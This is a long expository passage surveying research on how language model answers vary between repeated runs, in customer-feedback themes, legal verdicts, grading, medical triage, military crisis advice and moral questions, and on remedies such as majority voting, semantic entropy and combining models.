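A model recommending products chooses from items that already exist, but when a company asks for its customers' main complaints, the model also has to define the categories. One run might list "billing errors", while another splits the same complaints into "double charges" and "wrong invoices". This additional source of variation matters to a company that uses the categories to decide what to fix.

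Bagal and colleagues measured this with theme churn, the share of themes that have no match in the other answer. If two answers contain $K_1$ and $K_2$ themes, and $M$ of the themes in one match themes in the other,

$$\text{theme churn} = 1 - \frac{2M}{K_1 + K_2}$$

Theme churn differs from one minus the Jaccard index. Two five-item lists with three matches have a churn of 0.4 and a Jaccard index of 3/7, or about 0.43, so one minus the index is about 0.57. For any pair of lists, a churn of $c$ corresponds to a Jaccard index of $(1-c)/(1+c)$.

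Besides comparing eight models, the researchers tested whether a different way of working would make one model steadier. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 1,000 feedback records and three questions, about the main reasons for feedback, the main pain points and the most important feature requests. They requested ten answers to each question under three conditions:

- In the raw condition, the model read all the records at once and formed its own themes.
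- In the hierarchical condition, ten separate calls each analysed 100 records, and a final call combined the results.
- In the fixed-category condition, the model consulted a stored set of themes and subthemes, in which every record already had its labels.

| Condition | Theme churn | Disagreement in counts |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.765 | 0.244 |
| Hierarchical | 0.841 | 0.247 |
| Fixed categories | 0.104 | 0.000 |

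A churn of 0.765 corresponds to a Jaccard index of about 0.13, lower than ChatGPT's 0.18 in the shopping audit. Storing a fixed set of categories raised the index to about 0.81. Dividing the work into smaller batches did not help, so the improvement came from the stored categories.

The last column gives the difference between the numbers of records that two answers reported for the same theme, as a share of the larger number. If one answer counts 100 complaints about billing and another counts 76, the disagreement is 0.24. With fixed categories, the disagreement was zero, as expected when the model reads stored counts instead of estimating them. The model still chose which themes to report, and this choice accounts for the remaining churn. It always gave the same main reasons for feedback, but its pain points had a churn of 0.185. With three themes per answer, this would result from one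 theme changing in slightly more than half of the comparisons.

Themes that appeared in both answers of a pair stayed in a fairly stable order. In the raw condition, two matching themes switched order about 10% of the time. But only 47 of the 135 pairs of answers had at least two matching themes, the minimum for comparing order. A manager who asked again would therefore mostly see different priorities rather than the same ones in a new order.

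Instructions alone did not achieve the same effect. The researchers tried three sets of instructions and chose the one with the lowest churn for the raw and hierarchical conditions. The chosen set told the model to use standard names, keep the boundaries between themes stable and break ties in a fixed way. The churn of 0.765 comes from runs with these instructions. More records did not help either. For Claude Fable 5, raw churn was 0.55 with 100 records, 0.62 with 1,000 and 0.73 with 5,000, although the last figure is based on only three valid runs per question.

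Part of the difference between the conditions may come from naming, because stored themes keep the same wording, while a raw model may word the same theme differently between runs. To check this, the researchers made the matching more lenient. In a comparison with Claude Fable 5 on 1,000 records, raw churn fell from 0.62 to 0.44, while churn with fixed categories stayed at 0.15. Naming therefore explains some of the instability, but a large gap between the conditions remains.

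Each answer could cite up to five records as examples of a theme, and the choice of examples varied about as much with the stored categories as without them. Two managers who received the same themes and counts could still read different complaints and form different ideas of what customers wanted.

The experiment measured stability, and nobody checked whether the stored themes described the feedback well. If the stored set has no category for a new fault, every run that uses the set may miss it, while a raw model might notice it in some runs. Recommending different good headphones on different runs may not be a flaw, but a company that tracks complaints from month to month needs the categories to stay the same to tell whether a problem has grown.

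Fixed categories may also move the instability to an earlier stage. If a model creates the categories and labels the records, it could do so differently each time. Bagal and colleagues did not test how much the answers would change if the company rebuilt its categories from the same feedback.

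## Verdicts and personal advice

Two verdicts on a lawsuit either agree or name opposite winners; they can't partly overlap, as two shopping lists can. Researchers often report a flip rate for such judgments, which is the share of questions on which repeated runs did not all give the same answer.

### Legal questions

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, asked models to decide 500 hard cases that US federal appeals courts had decided 2–1. They used OpenAI's o1 to reduce each case to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side, and to change the names, because models had probably seen the original cases in training. They then asked three models from autumn 2024 each question 20 times, with identical wording and a temperature of zero.

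Claude 3.5 Sonnet named different winners in different runs on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. The researchers also gave 50 of the questions to o1, which always runs at temperature 1, and it changed its verdict on 14 of them (28%).

A question counts as unstable in these rates even if only one run in 20 disagreed, and such near-unanimous results were especially common for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. More runs also make a rare answer more likely to appear. If a model names one party in 95% of runs and the other in 5%, both verdicts will appear 23% of the time in five runs, 40% in ten and 64% in 20. A lawyer who asked GPT-4o one of these questions twice would have received different verdicts at most about 22% of the time, because even an evenly divided model gives the same verdict twice half the time.

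A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time. One commercial speech case depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the models found that it did in some runs but not in others. *Caveat Lector* (2024) similarly argues that when a legal question allows several approaches, some or even all of a model's differing answers may be viable.

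The three models were mostly unstable on different questions. All three changed their verdicts on 24 questions, about twice as many as expected by chance, but the correlations between the models' stability were below 0.2. This suggests that flips didn't only reflect how close the cases were, since the models should then have been unstable on much the same questions.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the steadiest model, sided with the party that had won in court 52.9% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o, at 53.9%. Guessing would match the court 50% of the time. Routine legal questions would probably produce fewer flips, since the judges had disagreed about every case in this test.

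### How a small change reverses a verdict

A model may favour one answer only slightly, but the verdict alone doesn't show this. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested a kind of grader that makes the step from probability to verdict explicit. For a yes-or-no criterion, such as whether a chemistry answer mentions a required fact, the grader returns a probability of "yes", which the researchers convert into a verdict using a threshold of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 therefore give the same verdict, while 0.49 gives the opposite one. The researchers define the grader's confidence as twice the distance from 0.5, which is 0.02 for a probability of 0.51 and 0.98 for 0.99.

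Suppose a grader's probability varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.05. With $m$ for its average, $\sigma$ for the standard deviation and $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the share of runs that fall on the other side of the threshold is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{|m-0.5|}{\sigma}\right)$$

| Average probability of "yes" | Runs with a "no" verdict | Chance that two runs disagree | Chance that ten runs are not unanimous |
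|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 34% | 45% | 99% |
| 0.55 | 16% | 27% | 82% |
| 0.60 | 2% | 4% | 21% |
| 0.70 | Almost none | Almost zero | Almost zero |

The scatter is the same in every row. It would hardly matter in a forecast, where it adds only 0.0025 to the average Brier score, but it reverses a third of verdicts when the average probability is 0.52 and practically none when it is 0.70. A large change in probability can also leave the verdict the same if it doesn't cross the threshold, such as a fall from 0.95 to 0.65.

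Most language models write a verdict instead of reporting a probability, and random sampling can change that verdict between runs. If a model's next token is "yes" with probability $p$ and "no" otherwise, two runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. This is 50% when $p$ is 0.5, 18% when it is 0.9 and 2% when it is 0.99.

A grader's flip rate therefore depends on how many close cases it judges. This may help explain why the judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* were much less steady than the pass/fail audits in *The Stability Trap*. Checking against explicit instructions probably produces fewer close cases than comparing two good answers.

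Grades on a scale have a threshold between adjacent levels. Rao and Callison-Burch rounded a grader's average level to the nearest whole number, so 3.49 became 3 and 3.51 became 4. Human grades have the same problem. The researchers averaged several raters' grades and rounded halves up, and in one set of learner essays, 46.8% of the averages fell exactly halfway between two levels. Rounding halves down would have lowered almost half of the reference grades by one level.

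Other errors have little to do with thresholds. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the most confident mistakes of Jev, one of the graders that return probabilities. Three language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts on those items, when about 50% would be expected if their errors were independent. Running the graders again, or replacing one with another, would not correct most of these mistakes.

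### Medical triage

In telephone triage, a nurse decides from a short description how urgently a caller needs care. In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, 50 invented cases and asked it to choose one of five levels of urgency for each. They ran each case ten times with identical wording and low reasoning effort. The level changed at least once in 20% of the cases. On average, a case received its most common level in 94.6% of its runs.

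Most of GPT-5.2's errors recurred in every run. It was right in all ten runs on 28 cases, wrong in all ten on 12, and right in only some runs on the other ten. Its average accuracy was 65.8%, or about 17 errors per run, 12 of which were the same each time. A majority vote could help only with the ten unstable cases. The model usually erred by recommending more urgent care than patients needed, which can crowd emergency departments.

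Web search made the model slightly more accurate but less stable. Accuracy rose to 70.6%, while the share of cases with a changed level rose to 26%.

The researchers' own system, ALLMTS, divides the decision into smaller ones. The model picks one of 314 nursing guidelines and answers its questions about the patient, such as whether vomit contains blood. The system then uses a fixed rule to recommend the most urgent level of care for which any answer is "yes". The final level changed in 6% of cases, compared with 12% when the model read the guideline and chose a level itself. Fixed categories also made the summaries of customer feedback more consistent.

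ALLMTS was also right 96.6% of the time, but this comparison favours it because the guidelines' publisher wrote the cases to test questions in those same guidelines. Its accuracy was 41% and 58% on two outside sets of cases. Clinical experts judged that many of those cases lacked details the guidelines require.

The way a patient writes can also change the advice. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote patient descriptions to sound more emotional or less certain, or changed or removed the patient's gender. Five models from 2024 and 2025 then decided whether each patient could manage at home, should see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. The researchers took the majority answer from three runs, which removes some of the run-to-run variance. GPT-4o's accuracy was 91.7% on the original descriptions, about the same as the doctors' 90.5%, but fell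 by 10.1 percentage points when the tone was more emotional.

An emotional rewrite might accidentally change the medical facts, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the majority of doctors gave the same advice for both versions. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points on average, and DeepSeek-R1-32B's fell by 14.2. The doctors' accuracy barely changed, partly because of how the researchers chose these cases. As in other tests of wording, the drops in accuracy can understate how often individual answers changed.

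*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) reworded medical exam questions to test much older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. In one example, reordering the description of a 72-year-old smoker changed the diagnosis from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to fluid in the lungs. However, some of the substitutions are questionable, such as replacing "auscultation" (listening to the body's internal sounds) with "stethoscope" (the instrument used to do it).

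### Military crises

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) gave five models from 2023 and 2024 an account of a fictional confrontation between the United States and China over Taiwan. They asked for written recommendations because military crises rarely come with a fixed list of options. For each model, they ran 20 simulations with 20 answers each, using an identical prompt and a temperature of 1.

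The researchers scored how much pairs of answers differed, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. In a separate test, replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, restructuring the sentences gave 0.17, and deliberately changing the meaning gave 0.37. They treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of some difference in meaning. All five models' answers differed by far more than synonyms or restructuring could explain.

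This score does not measure how often a model reverses its advice. Two GPT-4 answers scored 0.73 even though both recommended diplomacy through the United Nations and neither called for an attack. They differed in their military measures. One recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer and holding back further troops, while the other recommended spending $200 million on automated defences and letting crews use flares and sound cannons.

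Twenty rewordings of the prompt at temperature 0 produced less inconsistency than repeated runs of one prompt at temperature 1. For three of the four models compared, rewording had about as much effect as sampling at temperature 0.2. The paper's abstract says that rewording can have a larger effect than sampling, but for rewordings that keep the meaning, these results support that claim only at low temperatures.

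Newer models still vary when they choose from a fixed list. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from 2025 and early 2026 on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. In the escalation scenarios, a model advises a nuclear-armed state to choose one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Each model answered each prompt five times at temperature 1.

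A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts, with rates ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. DeepSeek did this on 42% of prompts, and 78% of its nuclear recommendations came on those prompts.

The researchers also shuffled the options before every run, so the figures include some prompt sensitivity. The effect was probably small in the escalation scenarios, where models chose each position on the list 17% to 23% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. It was larger for arms control, where Llama 4 Maverick chose the second of two options 65% of the time.

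A forced choice may also make advice look less stable than it is. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19% of escalation answers, often to combine listed options or attach conditions to them. A model that would recommend diplomacy backed by a threat must pick one if the list separates them, and its choice may vary between runs.

The models were much more consistent when their preference was strong. When asked whether a state should pursue nuclear weapons, they gave the same answer in all five runs on 99% of prompts, and the answer was almost always no. But consistency does not necessarily mean caution, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

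The legal, medical and military flip rates come from different numbers of runs and different settings:

| Study | Decision | Models | Runs | Settings | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blair-Stanek and Van Durme | Which of two parties wins | Three from 2024 | 20 | Temperature 0 | 10.6% to 50.4% |
| Blair-Stanek and Van Durme | Which of two parties wins | o1 (2024) | 20 | Temperature 1 | 28% |
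| Janiszewski and colleagues | Five levels of urgency | GPT-5.2 (2025) | 10 | Low reasoning effort | 20%, or 26% with web search |
| Jensen and colleagues | Five responses to a crisis | Eight from 2025 and 2026 | 5 | Temperature 1, options shuffled | 57% |

The crisis figure would probably be higher with 20 runs. The crisis questions had more options and no correct answer, so the figure does not show that newer models are less stable than older ones.

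### Moral advice

In 2023, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice about a moral dilemma, and that the advice still influenced users' judgments. The same chatbot could therefore push two people with the same question toward opposite judgments. The experiment used an early version of ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how often current models give inconsistent advice.

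Current models seem fairly steady when they can answer a moral question in a full sentence. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, collected 1.1 million replies from eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, about up to 105 short stories in six languages. They asked about each story in opposite wordings, such as whether an act was wrong and whether it was right. In 81% of the combinations of model, language and story, all the clear replies written as free sentences supported the same verdict.

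That figure leaves out replies that took both sides, and it includes stories about obvious wrongdoing. It also mainly measures the effect of wording, because the researchers repeated only some of the prompts, three times each.

Yes-or-no answers were more sensitive to the wording of the question. All eight models tended toward "no" in every language. On average, they were about 22 percentage points less likely to call an act wrong when asked "Was it wrong?" than when asked "Was it right?" So a person asking a chatbot for a moral opinion can get a different one by asking the opposite question.

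Some apparent reversals are only differences in how a model uses "yes" and "no". After a question like "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", one run might begin "Yes, it was wrong" and another "No, it was wrong". A program that reads only the first word would count these as opposite judgments. Huang and colleagues found that the first word conflicted with the full sentence in 31.3% of replies to negative questions, but in only 3.3% of replies to plain ones. Counting flips by the first word could therefore greatly overstate how often a model's judgment changes.

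Huang and colleagues classified the sentences with Claude Sonnet 5, whose classifications varied somewhat between runs. When they repeated two sets of 300 identical prompts, the classifications agreed 96.3% of the time in one set and 97.7% in the other, so about 11 and 7 changed. A flip rate of 2% or 3% measured this way could come largely from the grader.

### Public information

Questions about public services often have a correct answer, but a chatbot's answer can change from day to day. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a test in which staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They examined the answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, but the staff found a handful of clear inconsistencies,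 including one model that stopped giving a coherent answer altogether.

Full Fact's definition of consistency covers answers to the same question over time and in different wordings, so it combines run-to-run variance with prompt sensitivity and real change. A chatbot that gives an outdated benefit rate on Sunday and the correct one on Monday may not have been updated. If it gave the outdated rate in 30% of runs every day, a tester who asked once a day would see the answer change from one day to the next 42% of the time. Asking several times each day would help distinguish this variation from an update.

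Full Fact also found that several chatbots gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. This error is different from inconsistency, because a chatbot that made it every day would be consistent and would still mislead people in the rest of the country.

Language models can be unstable even on easy questions with fixed answers. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the leading model scored 92.4% on Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of whether models get easy questions right every time. Wrong answers on this test are easy to recognize, but a person who asks for legal or medical advice may have no way to tell which of two conflicting answers to trust.

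## Repeated sampling as a remedy and as a measure of confidence

Someone who gets two conflicting answers from a model can ask the same question several more times and keep the most common answer. Researchers call this method self-consistency. Many also use the share of runs that agree as a measure of confidence, assuming that a model repeats an answer more often when it is right.

### How self-consistency works

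Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method for questions with a single correct answer. It has three steps:

1. Prompt the model to reason before it answers.
2. Sample several chains of reasoning, each ending in an answer.
3. Discard the reasoning and keep the most frequent answer.

In one of their questions, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. When Google's PaLM-540B always chose the most probable token, it left out the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two sampled chains gave the correct answer, 25. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. The method relies on different routes leading to the same right answer while mistakes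 scatter over different wrong ones.

PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4% with 40 samples per question. Wang and colleagues recommend starting with five or ten samples, which usually give most of the gain.

### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each run is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. For an odd number of runs $n$, the majority is right with probability

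$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

| Chance that one run is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |

Voting reinforces the answer a model already gives most often, whether or not it is right. If half the questions in a test were like the top row and half like the bottom row, average accuracy would be 50% with or without voting, but voting would make the answers to half the questions more reliable and the rest less reliable.

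When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win without a majority. A right answer that appears in 40% of runs will win a vote over many runs if six wrong answers appear in 10% each, but it will lose if the other 60% all give the same wrong answer.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found this mixture of gains and losses on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, part of the GPQA science benchmark. Voting over 64 samples raised the average accuracy of two small 2024 models, Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9% and Llama-3-8B from 27.3% to 31.3%. But it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Some of these losses were small. For example, if a model is right in 5% of runs, voting reduces its chance to almost zero, a loss of about 5 percentage points. The largest loss on a single question was 47 percentage points,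 and a few questions gained 66 or more.

### Grouping answers by meaning

A program can count how many sampled answers are "25", but free-text answers rarely match word for word. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) instead sampled eight answers, put them all in one prompt and asked the model to select the most consistent one. In one example, the answers were all different lists, and the model chose the one whose items appeared most often in the others.

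With PaLM 2-L, this method scored 90.2% on GSM8K, about the same as the 90.4% from an ordinary vote. On TruthfulQA, which tests the truthfulness of free-text answers, 67.7% of the answers it selected were truthful, compared with 62.9% of randomly chosen samples. Accuracy on GSM8K fell when the number of answers to compare rose to 16, perhaps because the model miscounted.

The most typical answer may not be the best. When Chen and colleagues asked for the most detailed summary of each government report instead of the most consistent one, the chosen summaries matched expert summaries more closely. The method also returns only one answer, so the user doesn't learn how many of the other samples agreed with it.

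Semantic entropy measures this disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and used a language model to group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" do in reply to a question about the capital of France. In the simplest version, $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, and the semantic entropy is

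$$-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Suppose an investor asks a model ten times to name a company's biggest risk. Six answers say, in various words, that it is the loss of the main customer, three say it is debt, and one says it is a lawsuit. The semantic entropy is 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.90. A measure based on exact wording would treat all ten answers as different and give 2.30, the maximum.

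| Sizes of the groups | Support for the leading answer | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 70% | 0.94 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 60% | 0.90 |
| 5, 5 | 50% | 0.69 |

An even split between two answers can have lower entropy than a clear favourite with three stray alternatives, because entropy also rises with the number of groups. Anyone deciding how far to trust the leading answer should therefore also look at its share. Entropy also doesn't measure how much the groups differ in meaning. An even split between "sell now" and "sell next month" has the same entropy as one between "sell" and "buy".

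Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy separated the right answers of 2023 models from their wrong ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy based on exact wording.

Deciding which answers mean the same thing takes judgment. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one run and "1 October 1998" in others, the program put the answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged an error. Long answers make this harder because they contain many claims. For biographies, the researchers split the text into individual claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions.

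High semantic entropy suggests an error only if the question has one right answer. If ten runs each recommend a different good novel, the entropy is at its maximum even though none of the answers is wrong.

### How well agreement predicts correctness

The largest recent audit, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), found a weak link between agreement and correctness. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course collected 265,000 samples from three GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. The rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relationship. It was higher on AIME, a mathematics competition with answers from 0 to 999, than on GPQA's four-option questions.

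GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers but was no more accurate on GPQA than GPT-4.1 mini. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. In a smaller test of two newer models, with 48 questions sampled ten times each, majority answers with this level of agreement were wrong 36% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

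Some of the agreement came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled them, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answers fell from 50% to 29%, although the small sample makes the size of the drop uncertain. If the options stay in the same order, repeated samples can therefore agree because of an option's position rather than its content.

Agreement is still useful for deciding when to stop sampling. Ding found that stopping once a consensus had formed cut the number of samples by 60% without increasing errors. But Bahuguna could not use agreement to identify which questions would benefit from a vote. Bahuguna's rule accepted the leading answer after eight samples if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise took all 64. It was no more accurate than always taking 64.

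Reasoning can also make a model's wrong answers agree more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. Switching modes doesn't change a model's weights. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model were the same rose from 38% to 51% with reasoning on. This chance rose in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks).

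Concentrated errors make voting less effective, but reasoning also left fewer errors to correct. It lowered the share of questions that a model got wrong in more than half of its runs from 37% to 14% on average. On MATH-500, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and a vote over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors with or without reasoning. Hägele and colleagues found that longer reasoning goes with less consistent errors, which is compatible with these results because they compared longer with shorter reasoning, while Althoubi switched reasoning on and off.

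Giving more weight to samples that seem more confident is an obvious refinement. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes an earlier method of this kind that matched or beat ordinary voting with fewer samples. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods across eight models and five benchmarks, and none improved significantly on a plain majority. The weighted and unweighted votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

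All these tests use questions with answer keys, but grading written answers is closer to an open-ended judgment. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had GPT-5.4 score sets of four responses, one of them known to be the best, from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring response was the best one 71.7% of the time when each response was scored once, and 81.5% of the time when eight scores were averaged. Averaging three scores gave most of this improvement. The spread of a smaller judge's scores predicted its mistakes poorly, with an AUROC of 0.60.

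Much of that improvement came from breaking ties, which the researchers counted as errors. The tie rate fell from 20.4% to 4.5%. If every tie had been between the best response and one other, settling ties by coin flip would have made the two accuracies about 82% and 84%. Averaging probably did more to reduce ties than to make the judge more accurate.

### Errors that every run repeats

Repeated sampling, like averaging forecasts, does not remove bias. If a model has learned a common misconception, a vote over its runs may be unanimous but wrong.

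Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for consistent errors, where a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 samples and at temperature zero. Across Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but their consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. On a set of science questions, semantic entropy detected Llama 3.1 8B's inconsistent errors well, with an AUROC of 0.88, but its AUROC for consistent errors was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

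A model can repeat an error even on a question it can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) chose trivia questions that a model answered correctly in repeated runs, then put a short introduction before each one, such as a child's request for help with a school project. This sometimes produced a wrong answer. In the main results, 10% to 40% of these wrong answers came with high certainty, as measured by token probabilities and by semantic entropy.

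Many of the same questions again produced confident errors when the prompt had a different introduction, about two students taking a test. For a Llama model, the sets of questions that produced these errors under the two introductions had a Jaccard index of 0.27, compared with about 0.04 expected by chance. Repeating the prompt with its introduction would probably not reveal such an error, but asking the question without the introduction would, since the model then answers correctly.

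### Mixing models

A second model may not share the first one's mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that the larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a fully consistent error.

Other studies found much more overlap. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on Fermi estimates (rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities). Runs of a single model scattered independently around that model's average error, so averaging them removed the scatter. But the average errors of different models had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the calculation method. Combining all 15 models would have cut the typical bias by a factor of about 3.9 if their errors had been independent, but on one set of questions it did not reduce the bias at all.

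*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes shared errors with a simple formula. The error of model $j$ combines a factor $U$ that affects every model with a factor $\xi_j$ of its own, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two models' errors:

$$Z_j = \sqrt{\rho}\,U + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_j$$

If every model's error has a variance of 1, the average of $n$ models has an error variance of

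$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}$$

Averaging more models reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. At that correlation, averaging three models would leave 85% of a single model's error variance, and averaging a thousand would leave 77%. The study gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.2, averaging three people would leave 47% of a single person's error variance.

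The correlation of 0.77 doesn't mean that the models share that much faulty reasoning, because forecasters also make the same error when nobody could have foreseen the outcome. If three sensible forecasters give an unlikely event a 10% chance and it happens, all three have an error of 0.9. The human range comes from earlier research, whose questions may have been more or less predictable than the ones the models answered.

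Voting across models can also be less accurate than using the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of multiple-choice questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Shared errors may not be the only reason the vote did worse, since an equal vote gives weak models as much influence as strong ones.

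The overlap in Tan and colleagues' study is low partly because a mistake counted as shared only if the second model repeated it in every sample. The second model could also write any answer instead of choosing from a few wrong options. Overlap also depends on which models are compared. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among accurate models and among models from the same developer, although the study of Fermi estimates found no clear difference between models of the same family and others.

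Adding a less accurate model can improve an averaged forecast if its errors differ from those of the other models. Suppose two events both happen. Model A gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, so its average Brier score is 0.13. Model B gave 0.4 and 0.9 and has a worse score, 0.185. Their averaged forecasts, 0.65 and 0.70, score about 0.106, which is better than either model alone. The variance identity used earlier for repeated forecasts also applies to forecasts from different models.

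Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested this idea on 113 questions from a forecasting tournament. For each question they combined five forecasts from a pool of five models, with at most three from any one model, and they scored all 101 possible combinations. The best combination used two forecasts from a version of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained for forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

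Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model alone, but it was the hardest to replace. The best team without it scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the best score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other.

These differences are small, and the researchers chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it and gave no confidence intervals. They used at most three forecasts per model, so they never tested five forecasts from one model. They also did the research for each question in advance and gave the models fixed prompts. A system that searched afresh in each run might produce more varied forecasts from a single model. The study supports including a model whose forecasts differ from the others', but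 not any particular combination.

### Several estimates in one answer

It would be cheaper to ask a model for several estimates in a single answer. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked for five estimates with weights that add up to 1. In one example, the question was how likely it was that Tomasz, a keen hiker who records every bird he sees, drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the following estimates:

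| Estimate | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The weighted average is 1.925%. When Jhang asked for a single number in a separate run, the model answered 2%.

The format had no consistent benefit across several models and types of judgment, including guesses made after seeing an irrelevant number. Of the 45 effects Jhang had specified in advance, 11 were confirmed. Only one was larger than the smallest effect Jhang had judged important, and it was an increase in error.

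In a later experiment, asking for five weighted estimates instead of five unweighted ones raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points on problems whose probability can be calculated. Replacing a simple average of the same five estimates with a weighted one changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the increase came from asking for the weights rather than from using them.

The model writes each of the five estimates with the earlier ones in context, so they are not independent. The spread from 0.5% to 5% comes from a single run, and measuring how much the model's forecast varies between runs requires new runs.

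### Keeping the spread

Opinion fuzzing, proposed in 2025, samples answers across models, wordings and simulated perspectives, such as those of an economist or a sceptic. The user studies the spread of the answers as well as their average. For example, four wordings, three models, two perspectives and five runs of each combination would give 120 answers. The law of total variance can divide their spread by source, which would show whether the answer depends mainly on the model, the wording or chance.

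A sceptic and an enthusiast should give different answers, so differences between perspectives are not a fault, unlike differences between equivalent wordings. The average also depends on which perspectives the user chose, and adding a second sceptic would lower it. No amount of sampling will reveal errors that all the models share. The approach is a proposal that has not been tested on a large scale, but it covers sources of variation that repeating one prompt leaves out.

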